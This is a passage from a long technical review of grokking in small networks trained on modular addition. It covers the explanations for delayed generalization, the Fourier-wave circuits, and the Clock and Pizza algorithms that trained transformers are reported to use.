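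The retraction removed one argument without settling the original question, which Nanda had listed as open in the post. The question is awkward to test because the loss after memorization is around 10⁻⁷, so ordinary gradients are tiny and plain gradient descent barely moves unless the researcher greatly raises the learning rate. The best evidence against dsj's original claim in the literature of the time comes from a different task, sparse parity, where Barak and colleagues had already seen long plateaus and sudden drops with stochastic gradient descent. These patterns therefore don't require AdamW in general.

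### Peer review and reach

Nanda later reviewed his own post for LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022. He wrote that the conference submission was his first serious experience of peer review. He thought the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, though he gave Chan most of the credit. He regretted that the more interesting speculation was in Appendix E, and he found academic conventions "very tedious and irritating".

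He also tried to estimate how much publication had helped draw people into mechanistic interpretability. Acceptance by ICLR made the work easier to cite and more respectable, but he thought it probably accounted for less than half of the benefit. He thought a Twitter thread, which received about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views, had done much more to make people aware of the research. These are one author's impressions, and they can't be checked against what would have happened without the conference.

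The paper passed 100 citations in less than a year. Nanda discounted part of that total because many authors cited the paper only to show that the field exists. He preferred to count studies that would not have been written without it, and he named four that build substantially on its results, including *The Clock and the Pizza*. He was proud of the work but thought people often overrated it.

Nanda also calls it the joint first mechanistic interpretability paper at a top machine learning conference. He doesn't name the other, but he probably means *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang and co-workers, which ICLR accepted the same year. It traces how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence. Nanda's claim holds only if the field is defined narrowly. Kevin Meng and co-workers had already presented *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* in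 2022 at NeurIPS, another leading conference. They restored individual internal activations to find where a language model recalls a fact, then changed its weights to alter the fact. Many researchers would call that mechanistic interpretability, although Meng and co-workers did not reconstruct an algorithm step by step, as Nanda and Lieberum had for modular addition.

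## Why the network memorizes first and why it ends with waves

The mainline model generalized late, and its final solution consisted of waves at five frequencies. The delay and the waves need separate explanations because each can occur without the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained on the complete addition table also end up with waves, although they have no unseen questions and therefore no delay. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when a network had to pick out the one number in a sequence that is 10 or higher, a task that needs no waves.

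### The 2022 explanation of the delay

Nanda's explanation is that a circuit has several parts, and each part lowers the loss only if the others are in place. Early in training all the parts are rough, so improving any one barely helps and its gradient is weak. Memorizing needs no such coordination, so the network memorizes first. But memorizing takes more weight for every additional example, while the general solution takes the same amount however many examples there are. With enough data, the general solution needs smaller weights to reach the same training loss, so weight decay slowly moves the network toward it. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful, and progress speeds up.

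The two solutions have to be compared at equal loss because neither has a fixed size. A network that already answers every question correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits.

A small change to dsj's model shows that these premises can produce grokking. Keep the separate weight m_i for each training example, but replace the shared weight g with a product uv, so that the general rule has two parts that are useless apart. The output on example i is m_i + uv, the target is 1, and the remaining error is r = 1 − m_i − uv. With N examples, plain gradient descent on the squared error with weight decay λ gives

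$$\frac{dm_i}{dt} = r - \lambda m_i, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = N r v - \lambda u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = N r u - \lambda v$$

Suppose each m_i starts at zero and u and v start at 0.00001. On an unseen example the output is uv, which should be 1:

| Examples | Weight decay | uv once the training data fits | uv in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | small | 0.03 | 0.90 |
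| 100 | small | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With ten examples, m_i at first grows ten thousand times as fast as u. When the memory weights have removed the error, uv is only 0.03, and without weight decay training stops there. Weight decay keeps shrinking the memory weights, which leaves an error of about λ on every example. All ten errors push u and v in the same direction, so u and v grow at a rate of about 9λ and replace most of the memory weights. Halving λ roughly doubles the time this takes. With 100 examples, the combined push is so strong that uv overtakes the memory weights almost immediately. With one example, memorizing has a lower weight-decay penalty than using uv.

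The model shows only that the argument is coherent. A transformer might still memorize first for some other reason.

### Why the early gradient favours memorizing

Nanda assumed that memorizing is easy at first, and admitted that he didn't know how the network does it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, have since given a more detailed argument that covers networks with one hidden layer, no attention and small starting weights. They expand the gradient in powers of the weights and ask which statistics of the training data enter each term.

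The largest terms depend on how one input relates to the answer. In a complete addition table, one input alone gives no information about the answer, because if a is 5, each of the 113 answers occurs exactly once. These terms therefore cancel, and the first useful term involves both inputs and a product of two weights. If typical weights are 0.01, their products are 0.0001, so learning the rule starts slowly.

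A training set with 30% of the table is not balanced in this way. The number 5 appears as a in about 34 questions, and their answers cover only 34 of the 113 possibilities. A network can lower its training loss by favouring those 34 answers whenever a is 5. This hurts its performance on unseen questions where a is 5, because their correct answers are always among the other 79. This may partly explain why test performance can fall below chance during memorization. In a run by He and colleagues with P = 23, test accuracy fell from 5% to zero while training accuracy rose.

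Wang and colleagues also gave random answers to some of the training questions. Over the first 100 epochs, the loss on these questions fell faster than on the correctly labelled ones. Unlike correct sums, random answers sometimes repeat among questions that share a or b, and the network can exploit this repetition at once. This supports Nanda's assumption, at least for the earliest stage of training.

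### Sudden learning without memorization

Nanda's broader claim, the phase-change hypothesis, is that circuits with interdependent parts form suddenly whether or not the network memorizes anything. Nanda and colleagues tested this on tasks with so much data that a network almost never sees the same example twice. One task was adding two five-digit numbers, which has 10 billion possible pairs. Training and test loss fell together, so the network did not grok, but they fell in separate drops as it learned the different digits of the answer. When they limited the training set to 700 sums, the network grokked.

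They found the same contrast with random sequences that contain a repeated passage. The network abruptly learned to predict the repeated tokens when trained on unlimited data and grokked when trained on 512 examples, as it also did on the task of finding the number that is 10 or higher. A transformer can use a pair of attention heads to predict the repeated tokens. One head records which token came just before each position, and the other uses this record to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it. Neither head is useful alone in random sequences.

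These results show that the abrupt drop occurs even with unlimited data, while the gap between training and test performance appears only when data is scarce. They are weaker evidence about what causes the drop, because Nanda hadn't verified that his network formed the expected pair of heads, and he listed measuring the gradients on a circuit's separate parts as future work.

Another puzzle is how two parts that are useless alone begin to form. The explanation Nanda favors is that random starting weights already contain rough versions of both. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the preceding token, which makes the second head slightly useful. He also speculated that the smooth loss curves of large models are sums of many small phase changes.

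### Changing the data and the regularization

If the explanation is right, the amount of data and the regularization should decide whether a network memorizes, groks or generalizes at once. Nanda and colleagues varied both:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| P = 113, 10% or 20% of the questions | no generalization in 40,000 epochs |
| P = 113, 30% to 50% | grokking, later with less data |
| P = 113, 60% to 90% | immediate generalization |
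| P = 53, 30%, weight decay 1 | no generalization |
| P = 53, 30%, weight decay 5 | grokking |
| P = 113, no regularization | no generalization |
| P = 113, dropout with p = 0.2 or 0.5 | grokking in all three runs of each |
| P = 113, ℓ1 penalty of 1, 10 or 100 | no generalization |

The results for different data fractions match the pattern in the small model above. The result for P = 53 also fits, because 30% of its table is only about 840 questions, and memorizing so few takes little weight. The networks for P = 401, which generalized immediately, trained on about 48,000 questions.

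Generalization depends on more than the number of questions, however. At P = 401, networks trained on 10% of the table had about 16,000 questions and never generalized, while the mainline model generalized with 3,830. The general solution probably also requires larger weights when P is larger, because it has to separate more answers.

Weaker weight decay makes grokking slower, according to the paper's text and the caption of the relevant figure. But the epoch counts in the same passage show the opposite trend: about 3,000 epochs with weight decay 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 with 1, and 20,000 with 3. The first and last counts are probably swapped. Nanda wrote in 2022 that reducing weight decay only postpones grokking, no matter how small it gets. The networks for P = 53 may be an exception, though they might have generalized in a longer run.

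Dropout does not shrink weights directly, so its success suggests weight decay is only one of several pressures that can favour the general solution. The ℓ1 penalty penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it fails because it concentrates computation in a few neurons, whereas the wave algorithm spreads it over many. But the failure may come from their setup, since they tried no penalty below 1 and applied it through AdamW's rescaled gradients rather than separately, as with weight decay.

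### Making a network ungrok

In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Varma and co-workers turned the argument about weight size into predictions. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, but the general circuit does not, so the two are equally efficient at some critical training set size.

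Grokking should therefore be reversible. If a network that has generalized is trained further on a set below the critical size, memorizing takes smaller weights than generalizing, so weight decay should remove the general circuit. Varma and co-workers observed this and called it ungrokking. They also predicted and found semi-grokking near the critical size, in which networks generalize late and only partly.

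Ungrokking is particularly good evidence for the efficiency explanation, because a theory that the network is merely slow to find the general solution doesn't explain why it would later lose it. Similarly, in the small model above, cutting the training set from ten examples to one makes uv decay to zero. Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up with, but not why the memorizing circuit forms first. The explanation for that still depends on the argument about early gradients.

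### Grokking without weight decay

Other studies produced grokking without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar et al., 2023) trained a two-layer network to fit a polynomial with plain gradient descent. In lazy training, a network fits its data by reweighting its initial features, which barely change, while in rich training the features themselves change. A network that starts in lazy training can fit its training data with unsuitable features and learn better ones only later, which looks like grokking. The delay depends on how fast the features change and how well the initial ones suit the task.

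This is compatible with Nanda's account of what happens first, since lazy fitting is a way to memorize. It also means that grokking doesn't always require weight decay, though weight decay can still determine when it happens. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a result that a network with initial weights of scale α and weight decay of strength λ switches to the better solution after a time proportional to (1/λ) log α.

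Prieto and co-workers (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks without regularization so often fail to grok. Suppose a network answers every training question correctly, and each correct logit is g above the other 112. The loss is then about 112e^(−g). Enlarging all the logits lowers it without changing a single answer:

| Gap g | Loss on each question | 32-bit result |
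|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻³ | about the same |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | about the same |
| 22 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

Prieto and co-workers found that after a network has fitted its training data, the gradient points largely in a direction that enlarges the logits without improving the solution. This delays generalization. Eventually rounding errors stop learning altogether, which they call softmax collapse. When they changed the softmax to prevent this, their networks grokked without regularization.

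Nanda had found that the same rounding causes the slingshots. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these loss spikes act as a kind of regularization in networks without weight decay, such as the one in the original million-step run, because they disturb a memorized solution more than a general one.

Softmax collapse may also explain why some networks without weight decay failed in 2022. It probably doesn't explain every failure, because Nanda calculated the loss of his one-layer networks in 64-bit precision, which raises the limit on the gap from about 21 to about 41.

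Rounding isn't necessary for a delay either. The networks that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained to add modulo 31 generalized while their training loss stayed around 1.5, too high for rounding to matter. In all ten runs of one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the table for P = 113, the training loss rose while test accuracy approached 100%. These networks were trained with weight decay and an optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so vanishing gradients don't explain their delay.

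### Removing the delay by design

Most of this evidence comes from watching networks or varying their training. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the architecture instead. He rescaled the vector at each position to length 1 before and after every stage, so that only its direction could carry information. He also limited every logit to between −10 and 10. The networks otherwise resembled the mainline model, with P = 113, 30% of the questions and 512 neurons. The table gives the average epoch of generalization over ten runs, with an ordinary transformer with LayerNorm for comparison:

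| Learning rate | LayerNorm, weight decay 1 | Bounded, weight decay 1 | Bounded, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 | 2,400 | 2,480 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 | 1,560 | 820 |

In the bounded networks, training and test accuracy rose together, and weight decay either made no difference or slowed the rise. These networks still used waves. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in their logits preserved more than 99% accuracy.

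This is the most direct causal evidence that unrestricted size prolongs memorization, but the change has two effects. It prevents the network from storing information in the length of its vectors, and it stops the loss from approaching zero, so a useful error signal always remains. Yildirim also tested a LayerNorm network with a rescaled output matrix, and the delay persisted. But that network could still enlarge its logits by enlarging the vectors, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

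Yildirim also removed the delay by fixing the attention shares at one third for each position. The LayerNorm network then generalized without a plateau in all ten runs, even though its vectors were unbounded. Flexible attention apparently helps the network memorize particular pairs.

The bounded design does not help on every task. When the task was composing permutations of five objects, all 20 bounded networks memorized the training data but none generalized within 100,000 epochs, while eight of ten LayerNorm networks generalized. Fixing the attention shares also gave no meaningful speed-up on this task.

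### What remains of the 2022 explanation

The part about competing costs has held up best. It predicts the effect of the amount of data, and ungrokking confirmed it in a situation that Nanda had not considered. A theorem by Truong and co-workers (2026), as Yildirim reports it, makes the connection between size and delay precise:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

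The left side is the time between memorizing and generalizing, γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks the weights, and the fraction compares the squared sizes of the memorizing and the general solutions. Under the theorem's assumptions about training with weight decay, generalization is delayed only if the memorizing solution is larger.

The claim about weak early gradients now has a derivation, but only for simpler networks. Weight decay is no longer central to the explanation, since grokking also occurs with dropout, in networks that start in the lazy training regime, and without regularization if the softmax stays numerically stable. The idea that every circuit in a large model forms abruptly is still a conjecture, and none of these experiments tests it.

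### Why waves need less weight

One explanation for why the network arrives at waves compares solutions by their margin. The margin on one question is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, and a network's margin is the smallest margin over all questions. Larger weights give a larger margin, so a fair comparison holds their total size fixed. Margin matters in training because, for networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, the best solution under a very weak penalty on weight size approaches the largest possible margin.

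Morwani and co-workers (2023) worked out that solution for modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, and it sees the complete table. With the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single frequency, and the neurons together use every frequency. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the proof to sums of more than two numbers. For two numbers, a neuron with input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights q(c) has the form

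$$u(a)=\beta\cos(w_k a+\theta_1),\quad v(b)=\beta\cos(w_k b+\theta_2),\quad q(c)=\beta\cos(w_k c+\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

and 4(P − 1) neurons are enough, or 448 for P = 113.

A wave neuron adds more to the correct logits than a lookup neuron with weights of the same size. Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the term 2u(a)v(b), so apart from the factor 2, the neuron adds u(a)v(b)q(a+b) to the correct logit. If u, v and q each have length 1, a lookup neuron that responds only to 100 + 50 and supports only the answer 37 adds 1 in total over the whole table. A wave neuron adds √(P/2), about 7.5 for P = 113, because the same weights help with every question. This advantage shrinks when the training set covers only part of the table, as the earlier argument requires.

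The same arithmetic explains why a neuron should keep to one frequency. If it divides its weights equally between two, each wave is 1/√2 as high, and the product of three such factors is about 0.35. Two frequencies together then add only 0.71 of what one would. (The neuron also produces unwanted terms from u(a)² and v(b)², which other neurons have to cancel.)

The theorem describes the best solution but doesn't show that training reaches it, and its measure of weight size differs from the one used in ordinary weight decay. He and colleagues partly address the first limitation. When the weights are still tiny, the usual loss is approximately a constant minus a sum over all questions, where each term is the correct logit minus the average logit. Lowering the loss early in training therefore already increases an average form of the margin.

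### Frequencies competing inside a neuron

Random starting weights contain every frequency, so all but one have to lose out in each neuron. He and colleagues derived how this happens for small starting weights, squaring neurons and the complete table. Let α_k be the height of the frequency-k wave in a neuron's input weights, β_k its height in the output weights, and D_k the mismatch between their phases. D_k is zero when the output phase is twice the input phase. At first,

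$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dt}\approx 2P\,\alpha_k\beta_k\cos D_k,\qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt}\approx P\,\alpha_k^2\cos D_k$$

and D_k moves toward zero. No other frequency appears in these equations, so each wave grows independently, and it grows faster the larger and better aligned it already is. For matching phases and α_k = √2 β_k, the equations reduce to dβ_k/dt = 2Pβ_k². A wave that starts 10% lower than the leader is then 12 times lower by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold.

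He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide the winner. A hint of it appeared in 2022, when Eric Michaud projected a network's untrained embedding onto the main directions of the trained one and found that the numbers already formed a rough circle.

This derivation starts by writing the weights as waves, whereas Wang and colleagues derived the waves from the training data. If a is 3, the answer is always b shifted by 3, modulo 113, and each other value of a gives a different shift. Shifts give the same result in any order, so they share a set of patterns that each shift only multiplies by a number. These patterns are the Fourier waves. For the logical operation XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the same reasoning predicts patterns of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis, and the trained weights developed them.

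In their account, weight decay shrinks most neurons toward zero, and only those with a fast enough wave grow. In a test with P = 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93% of these.

He and colleagues also followed a network with 75% of the table for P = 23 and strong weight decay, and divided its grokking into three stages:

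| Stage | Main influence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | lowering the loss | weights grow, and every frequency in a neuron grows at its own pace |
| First generalization | loss and weight decay together | the leading frequency keeps growing, the others shrink, and test loss drops sharply |
| Second generalization, from about step 10,000 | weight decay | the remaining errors slowly disappear |

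These stages differ from the three phases of the mainline run, where the sum of squared weights fell while the circuit formed. Here, the weights kept growing through the first generalization stage. He and colleagues also describe the memorized solution as a distorted set of waves rather than a separate mechanism. If that holds for transformers, cleanup would consist partly of removing the distortion from each neuron's waves. But their network is much smaller and has no attention, so the comparison is uncertain.

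### Why only a few frequencies

These theories explain why each neuron uses one frequency better than they explain why the whole network uses only five. The networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies available for P = 23. Nanda likewise found a group of neurons for every frequency when he trained a network without attention.

More frequencies give the correct answer a larger margin for the same total height. In the worked example for the mainline model, five equal cosines have a total height of 5 and put the correct answer 2.41 ahead of its closest rivals. All 56 cosines would have a total height of 56 and put it 56.5 ahead, about twice the margin per unit of height. Additional frequencies must therefore have some drawback in the transformer, or training must eliminate them before they can help.

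A plausible reason the transformer uses only a few frequencies is that its neurons share an embedding. In the networks without attention that the theories cover, each neuron usually has its own weights for every input number, so its frequency takes no capacity from other neurons. In the mainline model, every neuron depends on the same embedding and the same four attention heads, and each additional frequency takes up two more directions in them. Weight decay could therefore favour a few frequencies that many neurons share. Nobody has proved this for the transformer, and Nanda's 2022 question of why five or six frequencies form remains open.

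## Different algorithms reported for the same task

Zhong and colleagues found that a network can turn the waves for a and b into waves for their sum in more than one way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer like the mainline model. In the other, they fixed the attention so that the equals sign always received equal amounts from a and b, which stops the attention heads from multiplying one input by the other. Both learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but the logits of the fixed-attention network had a pattern that the 2022 algorithm, the Clock, doesn't predict. The researchers named the fixed-attention network's method the Pizza.

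### Adding by averaging

Let x = w_k a and y = w_k b again be the angles of the two numbers on the circle for frequency k. Fixed attention passes on the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the line between them. The school formulas for adding two cosines or two sines give its coordinates:

$$\tfrac12(\cos x+\cos y)=\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},\qquad \tfrac12(\sin x+\sin y)=\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{x+y}{2}$$

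The midpoint therefore lies |cos((x − y)/2)| from the centre, at the angle (x + y)/2, or in the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. All pairs with the same sum modulo P have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

The midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. Doubling also removes the uncertainty about the side of the centre, because half a turn becomes a full turn. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough for this, and two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The useful approximation is |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than 0.17. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, it gives

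$$\tfrac12|\cos x+\cos y|-\tfrac12|\sin x+\sin y|\approx\left|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right|\cos(x+y)$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The output weights then compare the result with every answer c, exactly as in the Clock:

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_k\alpha_k\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

### Numbers on opposite sides of the circle

The extra factor is the same for every answer c, so at a single frequency it never changes which answer ranks first, but it does shrink the gaps between the answers' scores. For example, with P = 113, k = 1, a = 0 and b = 56, the two numbers are almost half a turn apart, so their midpoint is almost at the centre of the circle and the factor is cos(56π/113), or about 0.014. All the scores at this frequency shrink to about a seventieth of their full size, and noise can easily outweigh the differences between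 them. At frequency 14, the factor for the same pair is 0.98, so a network that uses both frequencies can still answer correctly.

Zhong and colleagues saw this weakness when they restricted the embeddings to one circle at a time. With one circle, the fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With the six strongest directions, which contain three circles, it reached 91.4% (a footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles). The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

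The embedding of the fixed-attention network also contained three weaker circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Two numbers half a turn apart at frequency k are a full turn apart at frequency 2k, so their midpoint there is far from the centre. The weaker circle adds to the logits a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For 0 and 56 at k = 1, the part before the second cosine is +0.9996, so the term supports the correct answer where the main circle barely does. Zhong and colleagues call this an accompanying pizza. Using the three weaker circles alone, the model answers only 16.7% of questions correctly. The researchers conjecture that such circles form early in training to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them until only a trace remains in the embedding.

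### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify many networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction. In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical. In the Clock, the logit contains products, so the effect of changing a depends on b and the gradients usually differ.

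Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is near 0 if a − b almost determines the logit and near 1 if a − b has no influence.

| Measure | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
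| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

To explore the range between these two networks, the researchers trained many networks in which each head used α times its learned shares plus (1 − α) times the fixed ones. They varied α, which they called the attention rate. Networks learned the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because a wider network has more capacity in its neuron layer, while each attention share is still a single number. They also expect hybrid networks that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

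The plotted results cover only runs whose embeddings were almost pure waves, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper does not explain how these add. The threshold for inclusion was strict, so some excluded networks may also use waves, with more noise.

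### How a layer of ReLUs doubles an angle

Pairs of absolute values are one simple way the doubling could work, but the groups of neurons in trained networks are less regular. Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention and P = 59, and worked out how these groups produce the doubling.

Each neuron receives its wave with a phase shift φ. The weights from the neuron to the possible answers c form another wave, cos(w_k c + ψ). In the network studied most closely, ψ was almost exactly 2φ at each neuron's main frequency, and the values of φ were spread fairly evenly around the circle. These two patterns are enough to explain the products.

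Leave aside the length of the midpoint, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency. The neuron then outputs ReLU(cos θ), where θ = (x + y)/2 + φ. As a sum of waves, this is

$$\text{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\dots$$

Only the third term contains the doubled angle, since cos 2θ = cos(x + y + 2φ). The output weight, cos(w_k c + 2φ), changes with φ at the same rate as this term. In a sum over evenly spread phases, the two reinforce each other and everything else cancels. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

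$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A real layer approximates this integral with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase sets where the curve is sampled, and the size of its weights sets the rectangle's width. The four-neuron combination N₀ − N₉₀ + N₁₈₀ − N₂₇₀ is a very coarse version, because its signs are the values of cos 2φ at those four shifts. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the largest unwanted wave is cos 6θ, at about 9% the size of the wanted one. With sixteen, it is cos 14θ, at 1.5%. Trained networks have more neurons per frequency than this, but the neurons are less evenly spaced. Yip and colleagues measured average errors of 3% to 5% at the four key frequencies of their main network and used the integral to prove a looser bound on the error.

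The regularities were common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

An experiment by He and colleagues also supports this explanation. They replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining, and the network still answered perfectly for a broad class of them. They concluded that the function only needs an even part, meaning a part that gives the same value for z and −z. This follows from the integral, because ReLU(z) is z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 contributes only the cos θ term, which cancels. Squaring also works, because cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ. Wang and colleagues proved that even with random phases, a network with matching output weights gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as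 the number of neurons grows.

In their proof, a and b have separate phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and the output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same additive rule in trained networks. The doubling that Yip and co-workers observed is the special case φ₁ = φ₂. A neuron with separate phases has the length factor |cos((x − y + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)|, so if φ₁ − φ₂ varies enough across the neurons, they are weak on different input pairs and the factor averages out. The Pizza's weakness therefore comes from equal phases rather than from ReLUs, and a network can have Clock-like logits without multiplication in its attention.

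The length factor is itself a sum of waves, which is why the weaker circles can make a Pizza's logits look like a Clock's:

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\right|\approx0.64+0.42\cos(x-y)-0.08\cos(2(x-y))$$

A correction of the right size, proportional to −cos(x − y), cancels the second term and leaves something close to a constant. The plain cosine formula then explains about 99% of the variance, up from 81% and close to the 98% that Yip and colleagues measured for a whole network. Zhong and colleagues removed the correction when they isolated one main circle. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with only about 75% for the Clock formula.

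### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one scheme, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

Under the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor. The theorem applies here because 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1. It can't be used this way for 113, which is prime.

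McCracken and colleagues therefore replace equal remainders with nearby positions on a circle. For a frequency f that has no common factor with n, let d be the step for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Adding d moves a number to the next point on the circle for f. An approximate coset around c is a run of such neighbours:

$$\{c-k_1d,\;\dots,\;c-d,\;c,\;c+d,\;\dots,\;c+k_2d\}$$

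In the mainline model at frequency 14, neighbours differ by 8, so a short run around 37 is 21, 29, 37, 45, 53. This run includes the numbers that almost tied with 37 in the worked example. At frequency 35, neighbours differ by 42, and the run is 66, 108, 37, 79, 8, which shares only 37 with the first.

Real neurons are less selective than this. A ReLU that receives a single cosine is active on half the circle, about 56 of the 113 numbers, and responds more strongly near the middle of the arc. The network adds these graded responses instead of intersecting sets. In that respect, the scheme restates the constructive interference that Nanda and colleagues had described. The new parts are a claim about how many frequencies a network needs and evidence that the pattern holds across architectures.

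The claim about frequencies is a theorem. Suppose the logits are a sum of m cosines of height 1 with random frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For n = 113 and ρ = 0.5, five frequencies satisfy this with δ = 0.17, which guarantees a lead of 0.85 at least half the time. The mainline model's five frequencies give a lead of 2.41 when weighted equally. A tenfold increase in n requires only two or three more frequencies for the same δ. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, trained with prime and composite moduli of very different sizes. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n.

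They also fitted the input to each first-layer neuron with the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency, and called neurons of this form simple neurons. Replacing the actual inputs with the fitted waves generally preserved accuracy in networks with up to four layers, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. When they trained networks on addition modulo 66, which has many divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets.

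This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' formulas for the neurons, which contain products of waves, because those formulas describe a neuron's output, while the simple-neuron formula describes its input. A ReLU turns one into the other, as the integral shows.

The experiments also provide evidence about why the mainline model uses so few frequencies. Networks with one hidden layer and no embedding used all of them, roughly n/2. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. This supports the idea that a shared embedding limits the number of frequencies, but the embedding can't be the only cause, since adding a second hidden layer has the same effect. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number drops.

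A weakness of the theory is its broad definition of an approximate coset. The definition allows k₁ and k₂ to be as large as n, so half or even all of the circle qualifies, and almost any neuron that responds to one frequency fits. The theory still rules out a lookup table, which need not group neighbours on a circle, but it can't distinguish between two methods that both use waves.

### Comparing the shapes inside the networks

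A second paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), treats the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency as a cloud of points, one for each pair (a, b), and studies the cloud's shape. If each neuron's phases for a and b are equal, two numbers (cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y) determine all the inputs, and the cloud fills a disc. If the phases are unrelated, four numbers are needed and the cloud is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If a Clock finished adding the angles before the neurons, the cloud would be a circle.

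They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's group had published. In both, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs at the frequency they examined, and the cloud was a disc. In hundreds of their own networks for n = 59, with either fixed or trainable attention, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close on the circle. They also used a method from topology to count the holes in the clouds. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The first layer usually produced a disc with both types of attention, and later layers in deeper networks tended towards a circle. Only networks that received a and b through separate weights produced a torus.

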